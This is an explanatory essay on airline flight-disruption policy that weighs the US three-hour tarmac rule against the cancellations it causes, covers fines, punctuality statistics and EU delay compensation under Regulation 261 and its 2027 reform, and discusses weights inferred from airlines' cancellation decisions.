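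The average delay for passengers on the cancelled flights rose from 283 minutes to 617. Everyone else's average hardly changed, although the small increases add up across 486 million passengers. Total delay rose by 57.3 million passenger-minutes, and passengers on the cancelled flights bore 91 per cent of the increase.

The time saved on the tarmac depends on when the airline gives up on the flight. Yan and colleagues tried three assumptions:

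| When passengers get off | Tarmac time saved | Extra delay per tarmac minute saved |
|---|---|---|
| They never leave the gate | 33.3 million passenger-minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| After 90 minutes | 19.3 million | 3.0 minutes |
| After 3 hours | 5.2 million | 11.1 minutes |

The middle assumption gives the study's main result of about three minutes. Put another way, the average passenger on a cancelled flight would have spent about two hours less on the tarmac and arrived five and a half hours later.

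The result held up well in some tests. When the simulation cancelled only 20 to 80 per cent of the flights, chosen at random, the ratio stayed between 2.8 and 2.9. It was 2.6 to 2.8 when passengers had to wait one to three hours longer before they could rebook.

Other assumptions changed the ratio more. If an airline cancels a flight from Boston to San Francisco, its aircraft is in the wrong place for the trip back. When the researchers assumed that a return flight was cancelled as well, the ratio rose to 5.5. Giving every aircraft 50 per cent more seats reduced it to 1.8. Even with unlimited seats it was 1.4, because passengers still had to wait for the next flight.

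Yan and colleagues also looked for a better rule. Raising the limit to 3.5 hours lowered the ratio to 2.5 minutes of extra delay for each minute saved on the tarmac. Keeping the limit at three hours but applying it only to flights due to leave before 5 pm lowered the ratio to 1.0, because people whose flights are cancelled earlier are more likely to leave the same day. Combining both changes lowered it to about 0.5.

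The case for the 5 pm cut-off is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Moving the cut-off to 7 pm doubles the ratio to 2.1, but part of the increase must come from the Calculator's higher limit for evening disruptions, which is 16 hours instead of 8. When the researchers used an 8-hour limit throughout, evening cancellations still looked worse, though by a smaller margin.

The combined version would also have covered only about a fifth of the passengers whom the three-hour rule covered. About 45 per cent of those passengers were on flights due to leave after 5 pm and would have had no time limit.

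### How much worse is an hour on the tarmac?

Kate Hanni, who campaigned for the rule, rejected the study because she believed the universities were biased and took money from airlines. Vaze replied that a research branch of the FAA had funded the study and no airline had contributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airline tarmac rule leads to more passenger delays, study concludes*.

A better argument for the rule is that an hour trapped on an aircraft is worse than an hour in a terminal, where a passenger can walk around, buy medicine or go home. Yan and colleagues count every minute equally because they had no data on how much passengers disliked each kind of wait.

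Their ratio does make it possible to calculate how much worse the tarmac would have to be. Let an ordinary minute of delay have a weight of 1 and a minute on the tarmac a weight of *w*. Time on the tarmac already counts towards a passenger's total delay, so only the additional harm, *w* − 1, is missing from the study's totals. Saving one tarmac minute therefore gains *w* − 1 and costs 2.97 minutes of extra delay. The rule is worthwhile if:

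$$w - 1 > 2.97, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 3.97$$

A minute on the tarmac would have to be about four times as bad as an ordinary minute of delay. An airline that counted an hour of delay as a cost of 40 euros would need to count an hour on the tarmac as nearly 160. The table applies the same calculation to other versions of the simulation.

| Version | Extra delay per tarmac minute saved | Weight at which the rule breaks even |
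|---|---|---|
| 3-hour limit, main estimate | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3-hour limit, return flights also cancelled | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 3-hour limit, unlimited seats | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.5-hour limit | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3-hour limit, before 5 pm only | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.5-hour limit, before 5 pm only | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A weight of four seems plausible for someone without food or a working toilet, but less so for someone with a comfortable seat and a phone signal. Requiring food and water after two hours makes the wait less unpleasant, which weakens the case for a strict time limit.

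The weight needed also depends on which minutes are worse. If the first three hours on board are no worse than time in a terminal, the rule's only special benefit is avoiding the 5.2 million passenger-minutes beyond the third hour, and those minutes would need a weight of about 12. A constant weight, however, probably understates the harm in the few extreme cases. GAO found that 83 per cent of the long tarmac delays between 2004 and 2010 lasted no more than four hours, but 41 flights waited more than six. A rule that applied only to the worst of these delays would avoid much suffering with few cancellations.

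### An effect that faded

The most complete evidence on cancellations comes from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Effects of the Tarmac Delay Rule on Flight Cancellations and Delays* (2016), which covers late 2005 to the end of 2014. Nearly all flights came under the rule at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The study instead compared routes where long tarmac waits had been common before 2010 with routes where they had been rare, adjusting for weather, congestion and competition.

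They also used a method called synthetic control. They took the tenth of routes with the most frequent long waits and compared their cancellations after the rule with those of a mixture of other routes whose cancellations had followed a similar path before it.

Both methods showed that the rule increased cancellations for three years, until April 2013, after which the effect disappeared. In that period, the cancellation rate on the routes with the most frequent two-hour waits rose by 0.56 percentage points, from about 3.4 per cent, which meant about seven extra cancellations a day. The increase was larger for summer flights and low-cost airlines.

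This largely reconciles the observational studies, because GAO looked at the first summer and Fukui and Nagata at the first two years. It is harder to reconcile with the simulation, which assumes that airlines avoid long waits only by cancelling flights. Airlines can also keep an aircraft at the gate until its turn to take off is near, or let passengers off and then reboard them. The tests with fewer cancellations don't account for these options, because every flight that wasn't cancelled kept its long wait.

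The three-to-one ratio is therefore best understood as comparing the harm of cancelling a flight with the benefit of avoiding a long wait. The rule's overall ratio of harm to benefit may have been higher in the early years. The simulation assumes one cancellation for each long wait avoided, but seven extra cancellations a day is about 2,500 a year, against roughly 1,400 long waits avoided. By 2014, long waits were still rare and the extra cancellations had gone, so the ratio was probably much lower.

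Nobody has shown why the effect faded. Airlines may have learned to manage queues better, or realised that actual fines were far below the maximum. The Inspector General's economists point out that airlines gradually flew less on the routes with the worst tarmac delays, which would lower average cancellation rates. Their data end in 2014, so they cannot rule out a later change.

### Fines as prices

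An industry representative told Fortune (2016) that the tarmac rule was delaying passengers unnecessarily as airlines tried to avoid "overly punitive fines". But by January 2015 the Department of Transportation had issued only 17 penalty orders, worth $5.24 million in total. The largest was $1.6 million for 16 Southwest flights, or $100,000 a flight.

Recent research suggests that fines of this size have a limited effect. In a 2026 paper, Fukui, Dresner and Miyoshi compared severe-weather delays at airlines that had paid penalties with those at airlines that had not. According to Ehime University's summary, *Are Penalties a Deterrent or a “Price”?*, long tarmac delays fell at some airlines after a penalty, but the improvements were mostly modest and did not always last. At others, long delays or cancellations increased. Penalties deterred less when they were small relative to the airline's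 net income.

Their unfinished follow-up work suggests that larger penalties reduce delays of more than three hours, but mainly for a short time, and that waits just under three hours may become more common. An optimiser would also avoid waits over three hours but allow those just under if its objective included the fine but gave no weight to passengers' time on the tarmac.

The limits are still three and four hours, but in January 2026 the department proposed enforcing them more gently (Federal Register, 2026). It would normally send a warning letter first, and would consider enforcement action for "widespread, systemic, egregious, or intentional violations". An airline that reported its own violation could avoid a penalty. In the formula above, this would lower *r*, the chance of a fine, perhaps to nearly zero for an isolated case. Airlines would then have less reason to cancel flights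 as a precaution, but long waits would also cost them less in expected fines.

One proposed criterion for setting fines is the need to remove any profit the airline made from the violation. This would make it harder for airlines to treat a fine as the price of breaking the rules, but only when the department decides to impose one.

A consumer advocate's article, *A stunning reversal for airline consumer rights*, describes the new policy as already in place and says the department forgave nearly 28 million dollars of penalties in five months. That total is close to the sum of the 11 million dollars credited to Southwest, 16.7 million for American Airlines over its treatment of passengers in wheelchairs, and 162,500 dollars for Frontier over chronic delays, described in U.S. Department of Transportation's *Frontier Airlines Order 2026-4-11* (2026). "Forgave" is a little strong, since American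 must spend 16.8 million dollars on passengers with disabilities instead. None of the three penalties was for tarmac delays.

### The fifteen-minute statistic

The United States also influences airlines by publishing how punctual they are. Official statistics treat a flight as delayed if it arrives at least 15 minutes late, so a flight 14 minutes late counts as on time and a 16-minute delay counts the same as a three-hour one.

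*Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices*, a 2015 paper by the economists Silke Forbes, Mara Lederman and Trevor Tombe, presents evidence that some airlines hurried flights that were about to miss the on-time threshold. Airlines differed in how they responded, and the researchers linked this to internal practices, such as staff bonuses when the airline did well in the official ranking.

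Hurrying a flight does its passengers no harm, but the effort might have helped more people elsewhere. Suppose an airline can save 10 minutes on one of two flights, perhaps by giving it the next free ground crew:

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 50 | 180 |
| Expected delay | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Delay with help | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Passenger-minutes saved | 500 | 1,800 |
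| Extra flights on time | 1 | 0 |

If an optimiser values passengers' time at 40 euros an hour, helping flight A is worth about 333 euros and helping flight B is worth 1,200, so the optimiser helps flight B. If the airline also adds a penalty of more than 867 euros for each flight that is at least 15 minutes late, the optimiser helps flight A instead. The penalty might reflect staff bonuses or the value of a good ranking.

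The same penalty discourages an airline from holding a flight for connecting passengers. A flight that is already 10 minutes late still counts as on time if it waits another 4 minutes, but officially counts as late if it waits 6, even if the extra two minutes could get 20 connecting passengers home that night.

The statistic is still worth publishing because it is simple, lets travellers compare airlines, and needs no private booking data. It does less harm when it only describes performance than when airlines treat it as a target. But in 2025 the department relied partly on punctuality when it credited Southwest with the last part of its penalty, which gives airlines another reason to care whether a flight is 15 minutes late.

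### Refunds and compensation in 2026

Airlines must automatically give passengers a cash refund if they cancel or significantly delay a flight, as FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why you should never cancel your own flight during an airline ground* (2026) noted in November. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 defines a significant delay as three hours or more on domestic flights and six hours or more on international ones. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *What's New* (2026) confirms that airlines owe refunds whatever caused the disruption, including the flight cuts during the 2025 government shutdown.

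Under the department's refund rule, a flight that receives a new number counts as cancelled, even if it leaves as planned. Since December 2025, the department has not enforced refunds in such cases if the passenger has a seat on the renumbered flight and it operates without a significant change or delay. The department is also considering a new definition of a cancelled flight.

Refunds give the airline a reason to find passengers a new flight quickly, because the airline keeps the fare of anyone who accepts the new flight. But the refund depends on the ticket price, not the time the passenger loses. Someone who waits eight hours for the replacement flight gets no refund, so under this rule the wait costs the airline nothing.

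A Biden administration proposal would have changed that by requiring airlines to pay passengers cash for cancellations and long delays within the airline's control. Passengers would have received up to 300 dollars for a domestic delay of three to six hours and up to 775 dollars for the longest delays. The department withdrew the proposal on 17 November 2025, according to Mexico Business News' *US DOT Clears Southwest Fine Amid Airline Deregulation Shift*.

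In the invented example, such a payment could easily have reversed the decision of an airline that counts only its own costs. Cancelling is 6,000 euros cheaper, so paying each of the 60 passengers on the cancelled flight more than 100 euros would make cancelling the more expensive plan. The passengers on the delayed flights would receive nothing because they arrive only an hour late.

The result would also have depended on who was responsible for the disruption. The invented airline has a technical fault, which US airlines have generally treated as within their control when they promise free meals and hotel rooms. But Cudahy (2026), in *DOT delays rule change on airline maintenance delays*, reports that new federal rules, postponed until 2027, may make it harder for passengers to recover expenses after mechanical problems.

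The department has already made one exception. In November 2025, the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify a flight-control computer on certain Airbus aircraft. The department then announced that it would not treat the resulting cancellations and long delays as within the airlines' control. Airlines therefore did not have to provide the meals and hotel rooms they had promised for disruptions they caused. An optimiser that counts only the airline's payments would assign a lower cost to stranding a passenger overnight in these cases.

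## European compensation: a payment after three hours

The European Union requires the kind of payment that the United States dropped in 2025. Under Regulation 261/2004, an airline usually owes each passenger between 250 and 600 euros if it cancels a flight at short notice or gets them to their destination more than three hours late. US tarmac fines, by contrast, go to the government. The European payments give an airline that counts only its own costs a reason to take some of its passengers' delay into account.

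### What an airline owes

The regulation covers every flight that leaves an EU airport, but covers flights into the EU from elsewhere only if an EU airline operates them. The amount depends on the length of the journey, not the fare or cabin. Someone with a 40-euro ticket can claim as much as someone in business class, whose delay would count for more in the 2009 competition formula.

The original law did not expressly provide compensation for delays. The EU's Court of Justice added it in 2009, for delays of three hours or more, in its *Sturgeon* ruling on joined cases against the airlines Condor and Air France. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/…* (2026) writes the ruling into the law, but this reform does not apply until 2027.

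The three-hour threshold applies only to the delay at the passenger's final destination. If a flight lands 40 minutes late and a passenger misses a connection on the same booking, the airline owes compensation if that passenger arrives more than three hours late. Compensation therefore covers delays from missed connections, which flight-delay averages leave out.

The rule is stricter for cancellations. The airline owes no compensation if it gave at least 14 days' notice. With less notice, it avoids paying only if it offers a replacement flight that leaves no more than an hour early and arrives less than two hours late. A passenger who arrives two and a half hours late can claim if the airline cancelled the original flight, but not if it delayed it.

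An airline can avoid the payment by proving "extraordinary circumstances". The event must not be a normal part of running an airline, and it must be beyond the airline's control. The airline must also prove that the event caused the disruption and that no reasonable measure would have prevented it. If an optimiser's records show that it found a plan that avoided the long delay, and the airline rejected that plan as too expensive, the airline might struggle to prove that it had done everything reasonable.

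Airlines have a separate duty to provide meals, phone calls and hotel rooms. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski (2018), in *Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality*, explain that this duty of care applies whoever is at fault, and that it cost airlines a great deal when volcanic ash closed European airspace in 2010. In Europe, a hidden defect like the one behind the Airbus computer replacements of 2025 would probably excuse an airline from paying compensation, but not from providing care.

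### A price with a step

The table shows how much the airline owes each passenger who claims, by length of delay to the booked flight. On the longest journeys, the airline may halve the payment if the delay is no more than four hours.

| Minutes late at the final destination | Up to 1,500 km | 1,500 to 3,500 km, and all longer journeys within the EU | Other journeys over 3,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
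| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 181 | 250 euros | 400 euros | 300 euros |
| 240 | 250 euros | 400 euros | 300 euros |
| 241 | 250 euros | 400 euros | 600 euros |
| 480 | 250 euros | 400 euros | 600 euros |

On a short journey, the airline owes each passenger 250 euros once the delay passes three hours, and the amount does not increase after that. Averaged over the whole delay, the payment is worth about 83 euros an hour for a three-hour delay, 31 for eight hours and 10 for a full day. The longest delays therefore receive the lowest hourly rate. Other costs partly offset this, because the airline must provide more meals as the wait continues and passengers can ask for a refund once departure is five hours late.

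The flights in the invented example are both short, and an ordinary technical fault does not normally count as extraordinary. The costs given earlier left out compensation, so the law changes them as follows:

| | Cancel plan | Delay plan, everyone 1 hour late | Delay plan, everyone more than 3 hours late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before compensation | 6,000 euros | 12,000 euros | 12,000 euros |
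| Compensation | 60 × 250 = 15,000 euros | 0 | 240 × 250 = 60,000 euros |
| Total | 21,000 euros | 12,000 euros | 72,000 euros |

The law leads an airline that minimises its own costs to operate both flights an hour late instead of cancelling one. If everyone were delayed by more than three hours, the airline would cancel one after all. Before *Sturgeon*, the long delay would have cost 12,000 euros and the cancellation 21,000, so the airline would have operated both flights however late they were.

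The decision can reverse even if the whole flight is not three hours late. The plans cost the same if 36 of the 240 passengers arrive more than three hours late, perhaps because they miss the last connection of the day. Their expected costs are also equal if there is a 15 per cent chance that all 240 arrive that late. An optimiser that uses expected costs will therefore begin to avoid a delay well before it reaches three hours, if it has a realistic forecast of how delays grow.

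### Unclaimed compensation

Passengers have to claim the money, and many never do. If a share *k* of those entitled to 250 euros claim it, the airline pays an average of 250*k* euros per entitled passenger. The cancel plan then costs 6,000 + 15,000*k* euros, which equals the one-hour delay plan's cost of 12,000 euros when *k* is 0.4.

| Share who claim | Average payment per passenger | Cancel plan | Delay plan, 1 hour | Cheaper plan |
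|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6,000 euros | 12,000 euros | Cancel |
| 11% | 27.50 euros | 7,650 euros | 12,000 euros | Cancel |
| 40% | 100 euros | 12,000 euros | 12,000 euros | Tie |
| 100% | 250 euros | 21,000 euros | 12,000 euros | Delay |

The University of Westminster assumed the 11 per cent claim rate in its 2015 cost estimates. At that rate, the law would not change this airline's decision. Claims have become much more common since then, but a reliable current figure is hard to find. The blog Refly puts the share of disrupted passengers who obtain compensation below 10 per cent but names no source.

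Low claim rates also affect some passengers more than others. If an airline estimates the cost of a cancellation from past payouts on each route, the estimate will be lower on routes where fewer travellers know their rights. The optimiser will then tend to cancel flights on those routes more often, even if nobody at the airline intends it. The airline could avoid this by using the full legal amount for every eligible passenger, but the objective would then overstate what the airline expects to pay.

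Claims agencies raise the effective price. They pursue airlines on passengers' behalf and keep part of the money if they win, which reduces what the passenger receives but not what the airline pays. According to Aviation.travel's *European Court of Auditors publishes report on Passenger Law EC 261*, the EU's auditors found that these agencies and dispute-resolution bodies fill gaps in enforcement. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski argue that the agencies can stay in business only because the payments are fairly large. If so, cutting the legal amount would lower the effective price in two ways, because each claim would cost the airline less and fewer passengers would find an agency willing to take their claim.

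### Four minutes less delay

The best evidence that the payments change airlines' behaviour comes from a gap in the regulation's coverage. It applies to every airline flying from Paris to New York, but on the return route it applies to Air France and not to its American competitors. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski used this difference to estimate the regulation's effect in *Can consumer rights improve on-time performance?* (2023).

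Some airlines are more punctual for reasons unrelated to the law, so simply comparing European airlines with others would not isolate its effect. But those reasons should mostly apply to flights both into and out of the EU. Suppose, with invented figures, that a European airline is 1 minute more punctual than its non-European rival on flights leaving the EU, where the law covers both, and 5 minutes more punctual on flights into the EU, where the law covers only the European airline. The 4-minute difference between these gaps is an estimate of the law's effect.

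The actual result was close to this. Flights under the regulation were 5 per cent more likely to arrive on time, and their average arrival delay was almost four minutes shorter. The data, as described in a 2018 account of the research, cover the 15 busiest airport pairs between the EU and other countries, plus some routes not covered by the regulation, from November 2016 to July 2017. The estimates adjust for the airline, the route and time, and whether an airport was the airline's hub. Departure delays fell by 4.92 minutes, compared with an average departure delay of about 10 minutes on international routes. Airlines are therefore unlikely to have simply padded their timetables, since padding would make arrivals look more punctual but not departures.

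The design is convincing, and its most obvious flaw probably makes the effect look too small. When an American airline's aircraft reaches Paris late, it will often have to leave late too, on a flight that the law does cover. The airline therefore has some reason to be punctual in both directions, which would narrow the measured gap. It is less clear how far the result applies to short flights within Europe, such as those in the invented example. The law covers all of those, so there are no exempt flights to compare them with.

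The average improvement was four minutes, and Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski saw no sign that airlines concentrated on flights near the three-hour threshold for payment. They attribute this to the hubs that most intercontinental airlines run, where a short delay to one flight can make a connecting passenger many hours late. Airlines may also have to reduce delays generally to avoid the payments, because early in the day nobody knows which small delay will grow into a long one. They might do this with better recovery decisions, or with spare aircraft and faster ground work, but the study does not separate these.

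The effect was strongest for legacy carriers, the older full-service airlines, and on routes with little competition. In the 2018 account, it ranged from 2.53 minutes on the most competitive routes to 7.78 on the least competitive. Competition seems to make a separate passenger term less necessary, since the law improved punctuality less where airlines had more rivals. But even on the most competitive routes, the prospect of paying compensation made flights more punctual than competition alone had.

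### Europe, the United States and the bill

In October 2025 the same two economists published *Air Passenger Rights at the Crossroads*, a report for the Association of Passenger Rights Advocates (APRA), a coalition of claims companies. According to SkyRefund, itself a claims firm, they found that flights covered by the European law were up to 70 per cent less likely than US flights to be more than three hours late. The Spanish news site La Voz de Lanzarote reports that research presented at an APRA event found the rate of same-day cancellations to be 20 per cent lower in Europe than in the US.

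APRA's members earn money from compensation, so they had an interest in the result. But the lobby group Airlines for America (2024), which opposed similar rules in the United States, also found that Europe had fewer cancellations and fewer very long delays. It put Europe's cancellations at about 1 per cent of flights and its very long delays at 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. The difference is probably real, since two groups with opposite interests agree on its direction, but the law may not be the cause.

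IATA objected to the comparison for that reason. Writing on its behalf, Reynaert (2025), in *APRA Report Relies on Flawed Comparators and Ignores Long-Term Delay Trends*, pointed out that American hubs have worse storms and that air traffic management differs. This criticism of the 2025 report is fair, so the earlier comparison between airlines on the same routes deserves more weight. Reynaert also argues that the law cannot have improved punctuality because European delays have risen since it began. This argument has a similar weakness, because traffic and congestion also rose, and delays might have risen even more without the law.

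The two sides also disagree about cost. Reynaert says APRA puts it at 1.73 euros per passenger but leaves out care and the handling of claims. He prefers a study by the consultancy Steer for the European Commission, which he says put the cost above 4.40 euros per passenger in 2018. He also cites a Commission forecast of 8 billion euros for 2025, or about 8 euros for each of a billion passengers.

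Reynaert (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of European Air Passenger Rights*, adds that less than 1 per cent of passengers benefit each year. By his figures, the cost works out to at least 800 euros per beneficiary, more than the highest payment the law allows. Unless one of the figures is wrong, much of the 8 billion must go on something other than compensation. ERA's *Revision of Regulation 261/2004* (2025), a joint position of airline associations, cites an estimate of about 1.5 billion euros for administration alone.

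A recovery optimiser should focus on the part of the total cost that its decisions affect. When it considers cancelling tonight's flight to Lyon, it should count compensation and care for the passengers on that flight. It should leave out most of the cost of the airline's claims department, which the airline pays whether or not it cancels the flight.

The total an airline pays in compensation can still determine which flights it offers. ERA, which represents regional airlines, cites Tus Airways, a small carrier that paid 950,000 euros in compensation in 2018, more than 5 per cent of its turnover. The next year, Tus dropped every route with doubtful profits or a high risk of delay. ERA chose this example to support its argument, and one airline proves little about the rest. But because compensation does not depend on the fare, it will be hardest to absorb on short routes with cheap tickets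 and small aircraft. Some communities that the law is meant to protect from cancellations may therefore lose their routes.

### Does the threshold make airlines cancel?

IATA's most serious complaint is that the law hurts the passengers it is meant to help. Reynaert argues, without giving data, that three hours is often too short to bring in a relief aircraft, so airlines cancel the flight and pay compensation, even though most travellers would rather arrive late than not at all.

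The compensation owed on the late flight itself cannot explain a decision to cancel it. On a short journey, the airline owes each passenger 250 euros whether they arrive four hours late on the original flight or eight hours late on a replacement. Cancelling therefore saves no compensation, and the airline must also rebook the passengers and perhaps put them up overnight. If the late flight is the aircraft's last of the day and its crew can still legally work, the three-hour threshold gives the airline no reason to cancel.

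The incentive has to come from later flights. Suppose an aircraft becomes available 3 hours 20 minutes late with two return trips still to make, a total of four flights with 150 passengers each. If the airline operates all four, each will be that late. If it cancels the first return trip, the second can run on schedule. The table assumes that every eligible passenger claims compensation and that passengers from the cancelled flights arrive 8 hours late.

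| | Operate all four flights late | Cancel the first return trip |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation with a 3-hour threshold | 600 × 250 = 150,000 euros | 300 × 250 = 75,000 euros |
| Compensation with a 5-hour threshold for delays | 0 | 75,000 euros |
| Total passenger delay | 2,000 hours | 2,400 hours |

With the three-hour threshold, cancelling saves 75,000 euros in compensation, so the airline gains as long as its other costs rise by less than that. With a five-hour threshold, it would operate every flight. IATA's argument is therefore sound for an aircraft with a long delay early in the day. It is less clear whether passengers lose when the airline cancels. Here they lose 400 more hours in total, but cancelling would be no worse if the airline could get the 300 people to their destinations within 6 hours 40 minutes. Cancelling would also let half the passengers arrive on time.

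Delays build up as they pass from one flight to the next. Gualini and Malavolti (2025), in *Flight Delays, Operational Responses, and Their Environmental Cost*, followed individual aircraft through nearly 1.2 million flights in Western Europe in 2023. Flights that left around 5 am arrived 14 minutes late on average, and those that left around 11 pm arrived 33 minutes late. Airlines recovered only about 5 per cent of a departure delay during the flight. Gualini and Malavolti describe the spread of delay between flights as moderate, but that result mostly reflects ordinary delays, some of which fit into the slack between flights, whereas a delay of more than three hours would not.

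The same law also discourages cancellations when the alternative is a delay of under three hours, as in the invented example. Its overall effect depends on how often each situation arises, and the available figures are not enough to determine it. Europe's lower cancellation rate is evidence against IATA's claim, as is SkyRefund's statement that a new report found fewer long delays without more cancellations. But both rely on the comparison with the United States that IATA rejects.

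Airlines for America also cites an estimate that 33 per cent of European airlines' cancellations were outside their control, compared with about 76 per cent for US airlines. This could support IATA, because if airlines often cancelled flights to protect later ones, more of their cancellations would be their own choice. But milder weather or different rules for recording causes would produce the same pattern.

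A better test would use the delay the airline expected just before it decided whether to cancel. If IATA is right, an airline should cancel noticeably more often when it expects a delay of 3 hours 10 minutes than when it expects 2 hours 50, and the jump should be larger when the aircraft has more flights left that day. Airlines have these forecasts and could publish the result if it supported them. Outsiders could instead repeat the comparison between airlines flying into the EU, using cancellations in place of delays. That would measure the effect of the whole law, not just the threshold, and only on intercontinental routes.

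Reynaert also claims that the threshold leads control centres to favour flights close to three hours late over flights that are already later. The arithmetic supports this claim too. Suppose one spare aircraft could cut one flight's delay from 200 minutes to 170, or another's from 400 to 190, and each flight has 180 passengers on a short journey. Helping the first saves the airline up to 45,000 euros in compensation and its passengers 90 hours in total. Helping the second saves its passengers 630 hours but saves the airline no compensation, because the flight is still more than three hours late.

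Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski found no such behaviour on intercontinental routes. It is more likely on short flights with few connecting passengers, because nearly everyone on board crosses the three-hour threshold in the same minute. An airline can remove the distortion by adding its own weight for each hour of passenger delay. In this example, the optimiser would assign the aircraft to the second flight at any weight above about 83 euros an hour.

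### The reform that applies from 2027

The Commission proposed in 2013 to raise the threshold to five hours or more, depending on distance. In 2025 national ministers backed six hours and 500 euros for flights of more than 3,500 kilometres, according to Travel Tomorrow. Parliament wanted to keep three hours and raise the lowest payment to 300 euros (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The two sides agreed in June 2026 to keep the three-hour threshold and the existing amounts. Parliament approved the agreement by 646 votes to 12 on 7 July (European Parliament, *Air passenger rights*, 2026). The Council approved it on 13 July, according to the law firm Mamo TCV.

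SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date and 23 October 2027 as the date from which most of the new rules apply. This fits the agreed text, which gives airlines a year to prepare while the old rules still apply.

The basic compensation stays the same, but several changes affect what an optimiser should count. The law will now list extraordinary circumstances, including dangerous weather, air traffic restrictions and some strikes. The list is not exhaustive, so airlines can still argue for other events, but it should make it easier to predict on the day whether a plan will lead to compensation. Because one minute can decide whether each passenger is owed 250 euros, the text also defines arrival as when the aircraft is at its stand with the parking brakes on.

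Slow rebooking becomes more expensive for airlines, because passengers who have not been offered a comparable alternative within three hours can book their own and reclaim up to four times the price of their ticket. That gives airlines a reason to find seats quickly, including on competitors' flights. But unlike compensation, the limit depends on the fare. Someone with a 40-euro ticket can reclaim at most 160 euros, which may not buy a last-minute seat.

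For long disruptions outside the airline's control, however, the reform will let airlines stop paying for hotels after three nights, except for passengers with specific needs, such as disabled people, pregnant women and infants. The cap limits airlines' hotel bills if another volcanic eruption grounds flights. With the cap in place, an optimiser that counts only the airline's payments would assign no hotel cost to leaving most passengers stranded for a fourth night.

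The reform also requires airlines at EU airports to let passengers off after two hours on the tarmac, unless safety, security, immigration or air traffic control prevents it. This limit is an hour shorter than the US one for domestic flights, and will presumably create the same trade-off between time on board and cancelled flights.

The duty to tell passengers about compensation is the change most likely to alter the effective price. Within 96 hours of the end of a disrupted journey, the airline must send each passenger who may be entitled to compensation an electronic notice explaining how to claim. Passengers then have nine months to apply, and the airline has 30 days to pay or explain its refusal. Payment will still not be automatic, but the Commission must study the possibility of further automation within five years. The invented airline would stop cancelling the smaller flight only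 if the notices raised the claim rate above 40 per cent.

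## Inferring the weights from an airline's decisions

Anyone who knows the invented airline's formula can calculate what would change its decision. Real airlines rarely publish their formulas, but outsiders can see which flights they cancel or delay. With enough of these decisions, a researcher can estimate an implied weight, which is one inferred from the airline's decisions rather than read from its software.

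### What US airlines cancelled in 2006

The FAA's ground delay programmes, which ration an airport's arrival slots, are a good setting for inferring an airline's weights. An airline that cancels a flight keeps the slot and can give it to another of its flights, so it has to weigh cancelling one flight against delaying others.

Xiong's Berkeley dissertation, *Revealed Preference of Airlines' Behavior under Air Traffic Management Initiatives* (2010), covers 624 of these programmes at eight US airports in 2006. They affected 167,584 domestic flights by 11 airlines and their regional partners. The airlines cancelled 5,584 of these flights, or 3.3 per cent.

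Xiong fitted a choice model, which estimates how each feature of a flight changes the probability that the airline cancels it:

$$P(\text{cancel}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-V}}, \qquad V = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g + \beta_2 s + \beta_3 n + \dots$$

Here *g* is the delay the FAA assigned to the flight, *s* is the total delay the airline could save on its other flights by cancelling this one, and *n* is the number of seats. Eight more terms cover features such as distance and fare. A single coefficient β is hard to interpret, but the ratio of two coefficients gives the rate at which the airline trades one term against the other. The last column of the table divides each coefficient by β₁, which converts it into minutes of the flight's own delay.

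| Change in the flight | Effect on *V* | Equivalent change in its own delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more minute of its own delay | +0.0100 | +1 minute |
| 1 more minute saved on other flights | +0.0017 | +0.2 minutes |
| 1 more seat | −0.0052 | −0.5 minutes |
| Seats on the route 1 percentage point fuller | −0.0042 | −0.4 minutes |
| 1 more flight by the airline on the same route | +0.0272 | +2.7 minutes |

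Airlines were about as likely to cancel one flight as another with 100 more seats and 52 minutes more delay. In Xiong's separate estimates for three large network airlines, 100 extra seats offset about 83, 99 and 191 minutes of delay. These figures reflect more than the weight airlines put on passengers' time, because a larger aircraft also carries more revenue and is harder to replace.

Assigned delays of less than 15 minutes had no clear effect on cancellations. Xiong suggests this may be because US statistics count such flights as on time, though airlines might ignore delays that short anyway. Each extra minute had the strongest effect when the delay was between 45 and 90 minutes.

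Xiong also tested whether large airlines protected their own flights at the expense of their regional partners'. With size, distance and other features held equal, the large airlines were slightly more likely to cancel their own flights. But regional flights are usually shorter and use smaller aircraft, and airlines cancelled such flights more often. Small communities could therefore lose more flights even if airlines showed no bias against their partners.

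The effect of fares in the model is less clear. Higher average fares made cancellation slightly more likely overall, which surprised Xiong, but they raised the probability at one airline and lowered it at another. The fare data were quarterly averages for each route, so they may be a poor guide to who was on a particular flight.

Earlier research partly tests whether competition protects passengers. Xiong describes a 2005 study by Rupp that found route competition had little effect on cancellations, and a 2006 study by Rupp and Holmes that found fewer cancellations on more competitive routes. Neither study accounts for the delays an airline could avoid by cancelling a flight, so the question remains open.

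Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. The dissertation reports that airlines preferred to cancel short flights, perhaps because they could wait longer to see whether the weather improved. But the abstract of *Modelling airline flight cancellation decisions* (Xiong and Hansen, 2013) reports that airlines were less likely to cancel shorter flights. Both report that airlines were less likely to cancel larger, fuller and less frequent flights.

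### Two prices for a cancellation

Airlines can also ask the FAA for a trade, offering to cancel one flight if another can have an earlier slot. Xiong studied 2,542 such proposals, each involving two to five flights, and assumed that the airline preferred its proposal to every other feasible arrangement of the same flights and slots. A program generated the alternatives and discarded any in which a flight would land before its earliest possible arrival time. Most proposals had six or fewer possible arrangements, but some had 1,545.

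For an average flight, with 108 seats and a fare of 118 dollars, cancellation lowered the airline's estimated benefit by 3.46 units. Each minute of delay saved on another such flight raised it by 0.0235 units. One cancellation was therefore equivalent to about 147 minutes of delay, or 148 in Xiong's unrounded calculation. A version of the model that allowed for similarities between the alternatives gave 106 minutes.

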